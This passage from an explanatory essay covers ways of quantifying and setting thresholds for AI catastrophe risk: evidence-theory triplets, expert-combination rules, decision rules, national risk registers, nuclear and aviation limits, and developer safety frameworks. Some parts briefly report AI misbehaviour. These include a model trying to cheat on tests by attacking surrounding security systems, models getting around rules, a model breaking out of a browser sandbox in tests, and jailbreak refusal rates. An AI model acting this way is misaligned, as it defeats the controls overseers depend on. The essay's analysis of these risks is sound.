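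The key risk indicators are the weakest part of this modelling when it is applied to superintelligence. Cybench ranks its tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and people had already found the flaws in BountyBench. Both scales stop at problems that humans have solved, but a superintelligence is by definition much more capable than the best humans.

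## Expressing ignorance and deciding without a single probability

An expert who knows almost nothing about superintelligence can still give a probability of catastrophe, and the number won't show how little she knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that analysts also record the expert's ignorance. His method comes from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

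### Belief and Plausibility

Suppose you have seen only three faces of a die. One has a star on it and two are blank. Lohn points out that three similar questions about the next roll have different answers:

- How strong is the evidence for a star? One face in six definitely has one, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6, or 17%.
- Could a star come up? Two faces in six definitely can't produce one, which leaves a "Plausibility" of 4/6, or 67%.
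- How likely is a star? One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, or 33%.

For AI, Lohn wants experts to give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), their certainty that none will ($N$), and their ignorance ($I$). He writes them as a triplet $[C, N, I]$, which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

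$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = 1 - N = C + I$$

If there is no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility are the same number, and that number is an ordinary probability.

In this system, weak evidence for a claim doesn't count as evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the Belief in his guilt is 0.8. The Belief in his innocence is zero, not 0.2, because an unreliable witness may still have accused the right man.

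Lohn thinks AI needs this treatment because ignorance matters more than randomness there. He cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The 95% measures how the models behave in the simulation, but nobody knows how far a real government would follow their advice.

### Combining two experts

Lohn imagines two experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. To combine their views, we multiply each part of A's triplet by each part of B's and work out what each pair supports. "Catastrophe" paired with "don't know" supports catastrophe, because "don't know" doesn't rule it out.

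Suppose first that both experts are ignorant about the rest, so their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8].

| A | B | Product | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe | Don't know | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | Catastrophe |
| Don't know | Catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 | Catastrophe |
| Don't know | Don't know | 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 | Either |

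The combined Belief is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. The Plausibility is 1, since neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe.

Now suppose the experts are certain that the rest means no catastrophe, so the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

| A | B | Product | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 | Catastrophe |
| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 | No catastrophe |
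| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | Contradiction |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 | Contradiction |

The contradictions add up to 0.29. Dempster's rule throws them out and scales up what remains:

$$\frac{0.03}{1 - 0.29} \approx 0.042$$

No ignorance remains, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance instead. The triplet becomes [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

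The same two experts' estimates can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending mostly on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%. An analyst who has only a p(doom) from each expert can't tell what they meant. This is the best argument for Lohn's advice to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

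Analysts can also discount an expert they don't fully trust. If they consider both experts 30% reliable, they multiply the certainties by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The two rules then nearly agree, both giving a Belief of about 0.08 and a Plausibility of about 0.6.

### Where the combination rules fail

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Ten experts who are each 15% certain and ignorant about the rest would together produce a Belief of $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. That might be right if each had discovered a different danger, but if they had all read the same articles, the rules would count the same evidence ten times. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average, when experts share evidence. It gives the two discounted experts a combined Belief of 0.052, which is between their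 individual figures.

Dempster's rule also contains a hidden starting point. When nobody is ignorant, it gives the same result as Bayes' theorem for two people who both began at 50% and then found independent evidence. Someone who moves from 50% to 15% has found evidence against a catastrophe, so two such people together should be lower still, at about 4%. But suppose the experts began at 1%. Moving up to 15% or 20% then takes strong evidence *for* a catastrophe, and the combined probability is

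$$\frac{o}{1+o} \approx 81\%, \quad \text{where } o = \frac{(0.15/0.85) \times (0.2/0.8)}{0.01/0.99} \approx 4.4$$

Nobody can say whether 4% or 81% is the better summary without asking the experts where they started.

Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict severely. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors, one 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and the other 99% certain of concussion. Each leaves 1% for a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning almost all the belief to ignorance. Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes and says that no rule is best in every case.

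### From a triplet back to a probability

Lohn also converts triplets into probabilities, using

$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

This leaves out ignorance. It gives 1/3 for the die, which works if the unseen faces resemble the ones you have seen. But Lohn also applies it to the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and gets 25%. This expert has evidence about only 0.4% of the question and assumes that the other 99.6% would divide in the same way. If she found slightly more evidence for a catastrophe and moved to [0.003, 0.003, 0.994], her probability would jump to 50%.

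Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%, for the original triplet. Lohn seems to favour something like this in a footnote that describes ignorance as effectively a starting probability of 0.5. For [0.25, 0, 0.75], an equal split gives 62.5%, but the formula gives 100%, which treats an expert who assigned three quarters to ignorance as certain of disaster. The formula is undefined for complete ignorance because it divides zero by zero.

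Lohn argues that the sceptics, who answered 0.1%, and the concerned group, who answered 25%, could have exactly the same Belief in a catastrophe, but this claim depends on the conversion. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], in which case they would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. With an equal split, these triplets give about 25% and 50%, so the example doesn't reproduce the sceptics' answer. Lohn offers it only as a mathematical possibility. Judging by the two groups' arguments, he expects their Beliefs to differ.

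Analysts can use the triplets without the formula, but then they have to be careful with Plausibility, because it is close to 1 for anything that nobody has evidence against. Lohn suggests that "alarmingly large" values might motivate stronger action on AI. But the Plausibility that a superintelligence would *prevent* a catastrophe might be just as large, which would be a reason to build one sooner.

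### Pearl, Aven and the Bayesian reply

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of evidence theory, as calling Belief and Plausibility "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl's overall conclusion in that 1990 paper, however, was that the methods for combining evidence can't make use of this richness, and that the resulting Beliefs are a poor basis for decisions. Belief measures how likely it is that the evidence proves a claim, whereas a decision-maker needs to know how likely the claim is to be true.

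An old puzzle shows how updating by Dempster's rule can go wrong. One of three prisoners will be executed, and each has a 1/3 chance. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will live. If B or C is to die, the guard has to name the other. If A is to die, the guard can name either, and A doesn't know how he would choose. Either answer eliminates one case, and Dempster's rule divides the weight equally between the remaining two cases. A's Belief that he will die rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But A knew in advance that he would hear one of the names, so he could have raised it to 1/2 without asking. This violates the rule for cruxes from the forecasting studies, that what you believe now must equal the average of what you expect to believe later.

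Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, makes a more general objection, quoted by Lohn, that probability "has to be removed from the definition of risk" and replaced by uncertainty. Aven regards probability as one tool for describing uncertainty, and thinks the number can hide how good the knowledge behind it is. A definition based on probability doesn't distinguish between an engineer who says 5% about a pump after studying thousands of pumps and a philosopher who says 5% about AI after thinking hard. Aven accepts the use of probabilities as long as analysts also describe the strength of their knowledge. That seems sensible, but it doesn't require a new definition, since someone who uses Kaplan and Garrick's triplets could add the same description.

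Bayesians reply that ordinary probability can already express ignorance. Suppose one person has seen a machine fail once in 4 trials, another has seen it fail 250 times in 1,000, and both estimate a 25% chance of failure. If the machine fails on the next trial, the first person's estimate rises to 40% (2/5), while the second person's hardly changes. An analyst can therefore judge how much knowledge supports a probability by asking what would change it. Lohn objects that a full distribution over possible values forces analysts to choose its shape, and they can rarely justify that choice.

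According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the Bayesian framework only requires a person's degrees of belief to be consistent with one another, so estimates of 0.1% and 25% both meet the requirement. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* accepts that people should quantify their uncertainty, but argues that a p(doom) of 15% is structurally different from the chance that a bridge collapses. "Non-canonical" means roughly that nothing singles out one value as correct.

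Still, stating a probability makes a forecaster accountable, as *A case for nuanced risk assessment* emphasizes. People can see who was right about AI progress and how an estimate changes with new evidence. Triplets are harder to score, because an expert who answers [0, 0, 1] to every question is never wrong. Lohn concedes that analysts have had much less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability, and that both are attempts to quantify the unknowable. He recommends them mainly for communicating risk clearly.

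### A decision with three futures

A government has to choose a policy even if its experts report mostly ignorance. In this invented example, a country can release a powerful AI now, release it in stages with tests in between, or declare a moratorium. The numbers are gains and losses in trillions of dollars.

| Policy | AI is controllable | AI is dangerous, rivals hold back | AI is dangerous, a rival releases it | Worst case | Largest regret |
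|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +20 | −90 | −90 | −90 | 90 |
| Staged release | +15 | −10 | −95 | −95 | 10 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 20 |

In the last of the three futures, a rival abroad causes a catastrophe whatever this country does, but having more AI of its own helps the country defend itself slightly better. A policy's "regret" is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same future. Staged release has regrets of 5, 10 and 5 in the three futures, so its largest regret is 10.

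**Sets of probabilities.** Instead of settling on one probability, the government can use a whole range, an approach called imprecise probability. Say everyone puts the future with the dangerous rival at 1%, while estimates for the middle future run from the sceptics' 0.1% to the concerned group's 25%. If $q$ is the probability of the middle future, the expected results are

$$\text{release: } 18.9 - 110q, \qquad \text{staged: } 13.9 - 25q, \qquad \text{moratorium: } -1$$

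Staged release beats the moratorium at every probability in the range, so the government can drop the moratorium without settling the experts' dispute. That comparison doesn't settle the choice between the other two, because immediate release is better than staged release only below about 5.9%. One common way to decide is to choose the option whose lowest expected result in the range is higher. The government would then choose staged release, whose lowest result is 7.65, compared with −8.6 for immediate release.

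This only works if the range is fairly narrow. A range from 0.1% to nearly 100%, which is one way to read Lohn's triplet with 99.6% ignorance, doesn't rule out any of the three policies. The government also has to justify two numbers instead of one. The philosopher Adam Elga raised another objection in 2010. Suppose someone puts the probability of an event between 20% and 80%. She might decline to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and later decline to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Buying both would have earned her 40 cents for certain. She can avoid this if she knows both offers are coming, but governments often don't know which decisions they will face next.

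**Maximin** uses no probabilities and chooses the policy with the best worst case. In the table it chooses immediate release, whose worst case of −90 is better than −95 and −100, although people usually think of the rule as cautious. It ignores a possible loss of 90 in the middle future to gain an advantage of 5 in a future with a probability of 1%. If the loss from immediate release in the last future were 96 instead of 90, maximin would choose staged release.

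The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for situations where people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives that could be intolerable. None of the policies in the table guarantees a tolerable minimum, so his defence doesn't apply. Maximin also ranks all the policies equally if extinction is possible under every one of them.

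The **precautionary principle** has several versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes an excuse for inaction but doesn't determine which policy to adopt, so a government could cite it in favour of either staged release or a moratorium.

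Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. The country would then have to choose the moratorium until someone showed that its AI was safe. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that strong precaution forbids every option, because inaction is also risky. The worst outcome in the table occurs under the moratorium. Defenders can restrict the principle to cases where waiting is tolerable and the activity might do permanent harm. Whether AI is such a case depends largely on what rivals would do, which is a factual question outside the principle's scope.

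### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems of this kind. Analysts who use it look for a policy that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is the best in none of them. They first agree with the people affected on a list of policies and goals. They then simulate every policy in thousands of futures and look for conditions shared by the futures in which a policy fails. They use what they find to improve the policy and run the simulations again.

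In the table, this approach favours staged release, which is never more than 10 worse than the best policy. Its weak point is the rival, so the analysts would probably add a measure to deal with that, such as an agreement on testing. They might also make the policy adaptive, for instance by switching to a moratorium if a test reveals a certain fault, though this helps only if the warning comes before the damage.

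The government considers probabilities last, when it asks whether the probability of the middle future is above the break-even point of 5.9%. Here that doesn't end the dispute, because the sceptics' estimate is far below 5.9% and the concerned group's is far above it. But the sceptics would see staged release as costing about $5 trillion compared with immediate release, while the concerned group would see it as saving about $16 trillion, so the two groups might compromise on staged release without agreeing about AI.

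Regret has a serious flaw as a measure, because it depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a crash programme that loses 30 in the first future, gains 30 in the second and loses 120 in the third. Its largest regret is 50. Since 30 is now the best result in the second future, the largest regret of staged release rises to 40 and that of the moratorium to 30. The moratorium is now the best choice by this measure, even though the new policy is unattractive and the outcomes of the old ones are the same. Practitioners therefore tend to use several measures and use the results to inform discussion.

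A deeper problem is that the list of futures always leaves out some catastrophes that no one has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning as a result. Maximin, regret and robust decision making have the same problem, because they compare results only in futures that someone has thought to include.

### How two governments assessed AI

In 2022 the American Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security, with Lempert as one of the authors. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who criticized extinction forecasts.)

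They gave rates where the geological record allows it. A supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, and an asteroid large enough to devastate the world hits about once in 10 million years. They reported estimates for nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. They gave no number for AI and called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain", partly because it depends on decisions not yet made. They also found little data and little rigorous modelling.

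Willis and colleagues didn't centre the assessment on probabilities because the evidence is sparse for many of the risks, and they thought that even structured expert elicitation would probably fall short for very new ones. They also worried that ranking such different processes by probability would hide more information than it revealed. Instead, they asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could unfold, what harm it could do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. They recommended that governments use these accounts to stress-test their plans and adapt them as conditions change. They also warned readers not to mistake low confidence in an estimate for a low probability.

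This avoids false precision but makes it hard to decide how much to spend on AI compared with asteroids. For AI, Willis and colleagues listed countermeasures including safer systems, human oversight and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. Under response and recovery, they suggested stockpiling food and medicine for nuclear war, but considered the category inapplicable to AI because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. That seems too pessimistic, because a country can store food without knowing what will interrupt the supply.

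British officials plan this way. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause.

The register has 95 entries, including eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, or above 25%. They assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious acts because malicious threats change faster. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen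 is rated 5–25% likely and has the highest impact score.

The matrix leaves out AI itself, which the UK government assesses separately as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials still consider how AI affects the sudden, "acute" risks on the register, such as cyberattacks. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* argues that probabilistic assessment works less well for chronic risks, and uses workshops and scenarios instead. Its entry on AI covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, cyberattacks, bioweapons and an arms race between countries, but doesn't mention people losing control of an AI.

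The bands are wide enough for officials to place a catastrophe from AI in the matrix, but which band they chose would depend on whom they asked. LEAP's 0.3% falls in the 0.2–1% band, and MIT's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in the 5–25% band. Classifying the risk as "chronic" avoids that choice. The term suits the kind of catastrophe that Kasirzadeh calls accumulative, in which damage builds up over years, but a sudden takeover would be an acute emergency.

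In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the 2026 edition classifies it the same way. As long as officials assess loss of control only as part of a chronic risk, they don't have to give it a likelihood band or describe a reasonable worst case for emergency planners.

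## Setting the level of risk that is too high

British regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

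A risk threshold is the combination of likelihood and severity that a regulator or company will not accept. No government has set one for AI catastrophes.

### Limits for reactors and aircraft

In the United States, the NRC based its limits on risks people already face. Under its safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that a plant's neighbours have from other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the first limit is roughly 5 in 10 million a year. The goals are policy, not regulation, but they have influenced the NRC's rules.

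Engineers can't easily calculate deaths among people living near a reactor, so they also limit the probability of damage to the reactor core. The NRC (2000) recorded that its advisory committee had recommended a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, put the French limit at 1 in 100,000.

Yearly averages can hide short periods of high risk, as the NRC (1998) warned about reactors in temporary configurations. If half of a plant's yearly risk falls in a single week, the rate during that week is 26 times the average. An AI model's risk could be similarly concentrated in the weeks after its release or during one training run.

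*System Design and Analysis* (2024), non-binding guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), matches the severity of a failure with a term for how likely it may be, and matches that term with a numerical probability.

| Effect of the failure | How rare it has to be | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: injuries possible, much smaller safety margins | "Remote" | about $10^{-5}$ or less |
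| Hazardous: a few people seriously hurt or killed | "Extremely remote" | about $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | about $10^{-9}$ or less |

The last figure, one in a billion, came from dividing a larger limit. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the goal became less than one. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill people, so each may contribute a hundredth of that limit, or $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

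The FAA requires more than meeting the numerical probability limit. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be, with narrow exceptions for physically implausible failures and extremely rare conditions. The FAA also generally considers a calculation insufficient on its own because the analysis is too uncertain.

### Curves of frequency against deaths

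A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between people dying separately and everyone dying together. If each person has a one in a million chance of dying from some technology each year, that could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year among 8 billion people, or a one in a million chance each year that everyone dies.

Regulators therefore also limit the frequency of large accidents, using a version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve called an F–N diagram. For each number of deaths $N$, it plots the frequency $F$ of accidents that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a line that the curve must stay below:

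$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{a}}$$

An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare when $a = 1$ and a hundred times as rare when $a = 2$. The higher value reflects a special aversion to large disasters. The constant $C$ sets how strict the line is overall.

Suppose the limit for accidents with at least 1,000 deaths is once in 10,000 years, and $a = 1$. The line then allows accidents with at least 100 deaths once in 1,000 years and those with at least 10 deaths once in 100 years. A chemical plant that kills at least 10 people once in 200 years, at least 100 once in 2,000 years and at least 1,000 once in 5,000 years meets the limits for 10 and 100 deaths but exceeds the limit for 1,000.

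Countries differ widely on what level of risk is too high. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which, for accidents with 1,000 deaths, British authorities rejected a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000 for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities rejected 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

Extending even the British line to global catastrophes gives strange results. With $a = 1$, an event that kills 800 million people could happen only once in 8 billion years. The LEAP panel's median forecast of 0.3% by 2030 is about 0.07% per year, roughly five million times that limit. But an asteroid large enough to devastate the world hits about once in 10 million years, by RAND's figure, which is 800 times as often as the limit allows. A limit set for chemical tankers therefore can't be used to decide how much risk of a global catastrophe to accept, and an AI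 regulator would have to choose a new one.

### Prohibitions alongside probabilities

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet et al., December 2025) compares five industries. All five combine probabilistic analysis with deterministic analysis, in which the system must survive a specified event, however unlikely.

- Nuclear power: the plant has to withstand a list of severe accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. Operators also calculate the probabilities of thousands of other sequences.
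- Aviation: an aircraft has to be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.
- Finance: banks estimate how likely they are to lose a given amount, but supervisors also test whether they would survive a specified recession.
- Cybersecurity: a widely used score rates how severe a software flaw is and largely sets aside how likely anyone is to exploit it. Insurers want probabilities and dollar amounts as well.
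- Submarines: the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that a hull will stay watertight only on evidence that inspectors can check. It rejects probabilities for this purpose because nobody can verify them, though engineers have used them to study new hazards such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

Each kind of analysis catches things the other misses. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a combination of several equipment failures and human errors that a list of specified accidents did not include. A probabilistic analysis may assign a very low probability to an event that the designers could simply have made survivable.

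Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove that these harms can't happen. They explain that developers currently can't prove this because a general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody can list every accident it must withstand. Models also sometimes find ways around rules, and loss of control can't be tested directly. They therefore call for research into AI whose safety can be proved.

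The demand for zero risk goes further than the precedents cited for it. The take-off rule guarantees that an aircraft can survive one specified failure, and aircraft still crash. A proof about an AI system would also depend on assumptions about its hardware and surroundings that could be wrong, as Ord and colleagues pointed out about all risk calculations. The only way to be sure that a superintelligence causes no catastrophe is not to build one. The FAA's rule against single failures seems a more realistic model, since a regulator could require that no single fault, stolen password or careless employee can cause a catastrophe.

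### From acceptable risk to a test of capability

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they say safeguards must be in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have them, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording allowed them to define these by capability instead of by probability and harm.

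Capabilities are much easier to measure than risk. A developer can test whether a model finds software flaws, but the risk also depends on how many criminals want to use the model and how well their targets defend themselves. However, a capability threshold may be set at the wrong level. Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could cause great harm without asking how likely that was. Thresholds for different dangers may then allow very different amounts of risk.

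One recommendation is to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to set the capability threshold at the point where a system would exceed that risk. Where the danger already exists without AI, the limit should apply to the risk AI adds, measured in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

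Without a stated limit on risk, the same forecasts can support either allowing or forbidding an AI. In the epidemic forecasts described earlier, the median expert thought an AI that matches top virologists would raise the yearly probability of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, or to 0.4% with safeguards. A regulator who accepts an increase of at most 0.2 percentage points would forbid such an AI without the safeguards and allow it with them. If the limit were 0.05 points, the regulator would forbid it even with the safeguards.

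### What "Critical", "low" and "material" stand for

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

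The evidence was mainly about capability. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. Because it might have seen some of them in training, OpenAI built another set from 20 recent flaws, and Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the underlying computer.

OpenAI then concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted at first to a small group of testers. It gave no probability. The closest figure comes from a test of attempts to get around the model's restrictions, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. If an attacker could make 30 independent attempts with those odds, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 93%.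 OpenAI has further layers of protection, including monitoring, so this isn't the chance of a successful attack, which we can't work out from the published figures. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic has described likelihood in words rather than numbers. It rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. These ratings imply that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but the rise could have been from one in a million to one in 10,000, or from 1% to 3%.

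People disagree widely about what probability words such as "very low" mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Vague words are a bigger problem when the possible harm is severe. Most people would call a 0.1% chance "very low", but a 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. The FAA avoided this ambiguity by giving "extremely improbable" a number.

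American lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its likelihood. California's SB 53, with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. That version prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

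Neither law sets a probability, so a court would have to decide whether "material" means, say, 1% or 0.01%. American courts often judge whether a risk was unreasonable by weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected harm, much as in the earlier break-even calculation. Under that approach, even a very small risk of a catastrophe could be unreasonable if a cheap precaution would reduce it.

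### Showing that a rare failure is rare

A numerical limit is only useful if someone can check whether a system meets it. Suppose failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, we need a clean record so long that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were $\lambda$ or higher:

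$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year requires about 30,000 system-years without a failure, or about 47,000 system-years if one failure occurs.

The world's nuclear power reactors have together run for only about 20,000 years. At least five had core meltdowns in that time, while we would expect two at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Three of the five were at Fukushima in 2011 and had the same cause, a tsunami.

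If ten companies each ran one leading AI model, they would need 3,000 years to accumulate 30,000 model-years, but they replace their models within months. Running 30,000 copies of one model for a year wouldn't solve this, because the formula assumes that the copies fail independently, and copies of one model may all fail together.

The formula also applies to laboratory tests. After $n$ tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. OpenAI gave Astra very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but even 300 clean tests would only show that the rate is below 1%, which could still mean about 100 attempts in 10,000 such tasks. The calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

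Engineers test the parts of a system separately because showing directly that the whole system rarely fails can take too long. Verifying a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or a century of flying for 10,000 aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each. But if a catastrophe happens only when two barriers fail in the same year, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing that year, the annual probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Showing that a barrier's annual chance of failure is below 1% takes only about 300 years of operation without a failure.

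The saving requires the barriers to be independent. A shared cause that defeats both once in 1,000 years would raise the risk to 11 times the limit. It would take 3,000 years to show from experience alone that no shared cause is that common, and the full 30,000 to show that none is more common than the limit. An aircraft designer can separate two hydraulic lines and inspect them, but it's harder to show that an AI model and the model monitoring it don't share a weakness, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data.

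### Dividing one limit among many developers

Suppose a society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe from AI. If ten developers each treat that as their own limit, the total could reach about 1 in 1,000. Equal shares would give each developer 1 in 100,000, and a developer with five models would have to keep each below 1 in 500,000. Verifying that from the models' track record would take 1.5 million model-years without a catastrophe.

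Regulators already divide limits in this way. According to Koessler and colleagues, American rocket launches used to have separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total is about the same, but a company can now accept more of one danger if it reduces another.

Equal shares would be simple but probably wasteful, because a developer of small models may not need its share, and none would be left for a new company. A government could let developers trade their shares, like pollution permits. But a government can measure the sulphur from a chimney, whereas it would have to estimate a model's risk using methods whose results differ by large factors.

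Another difficulty is assigning the risk of misuse to individual developers. If an attacker could get the same help from any of ten models, the attack would have happened without any one of them. Each developer's added risk would then be zero, even though the ten models together made the attack possible. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. To prevent this, a regulator could compare the risk with what it would be if none of the models existed, and divide the increase among the developers.

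### Whether to set numbers now

The main objection to numerical limits is that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to compare with a limit. Nuclear risk estimates can also change a lot, despite decades of operating data. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, described two plants in Tennessee with the same reactor design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as the other, then recalculated and found that it was twice as likely.

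A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a model can be released only when its estimated risk is below the limit, a company can choose favourable assumptions, and the result may look more objective than it is. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different outside assessors about each step of an attack, so that none of them knows which answer would bring the total below the limit. The regulator could also make its own estimate. It may need to do so anyway, because companies know what their models can do, but governments have the intelligence about attackers.

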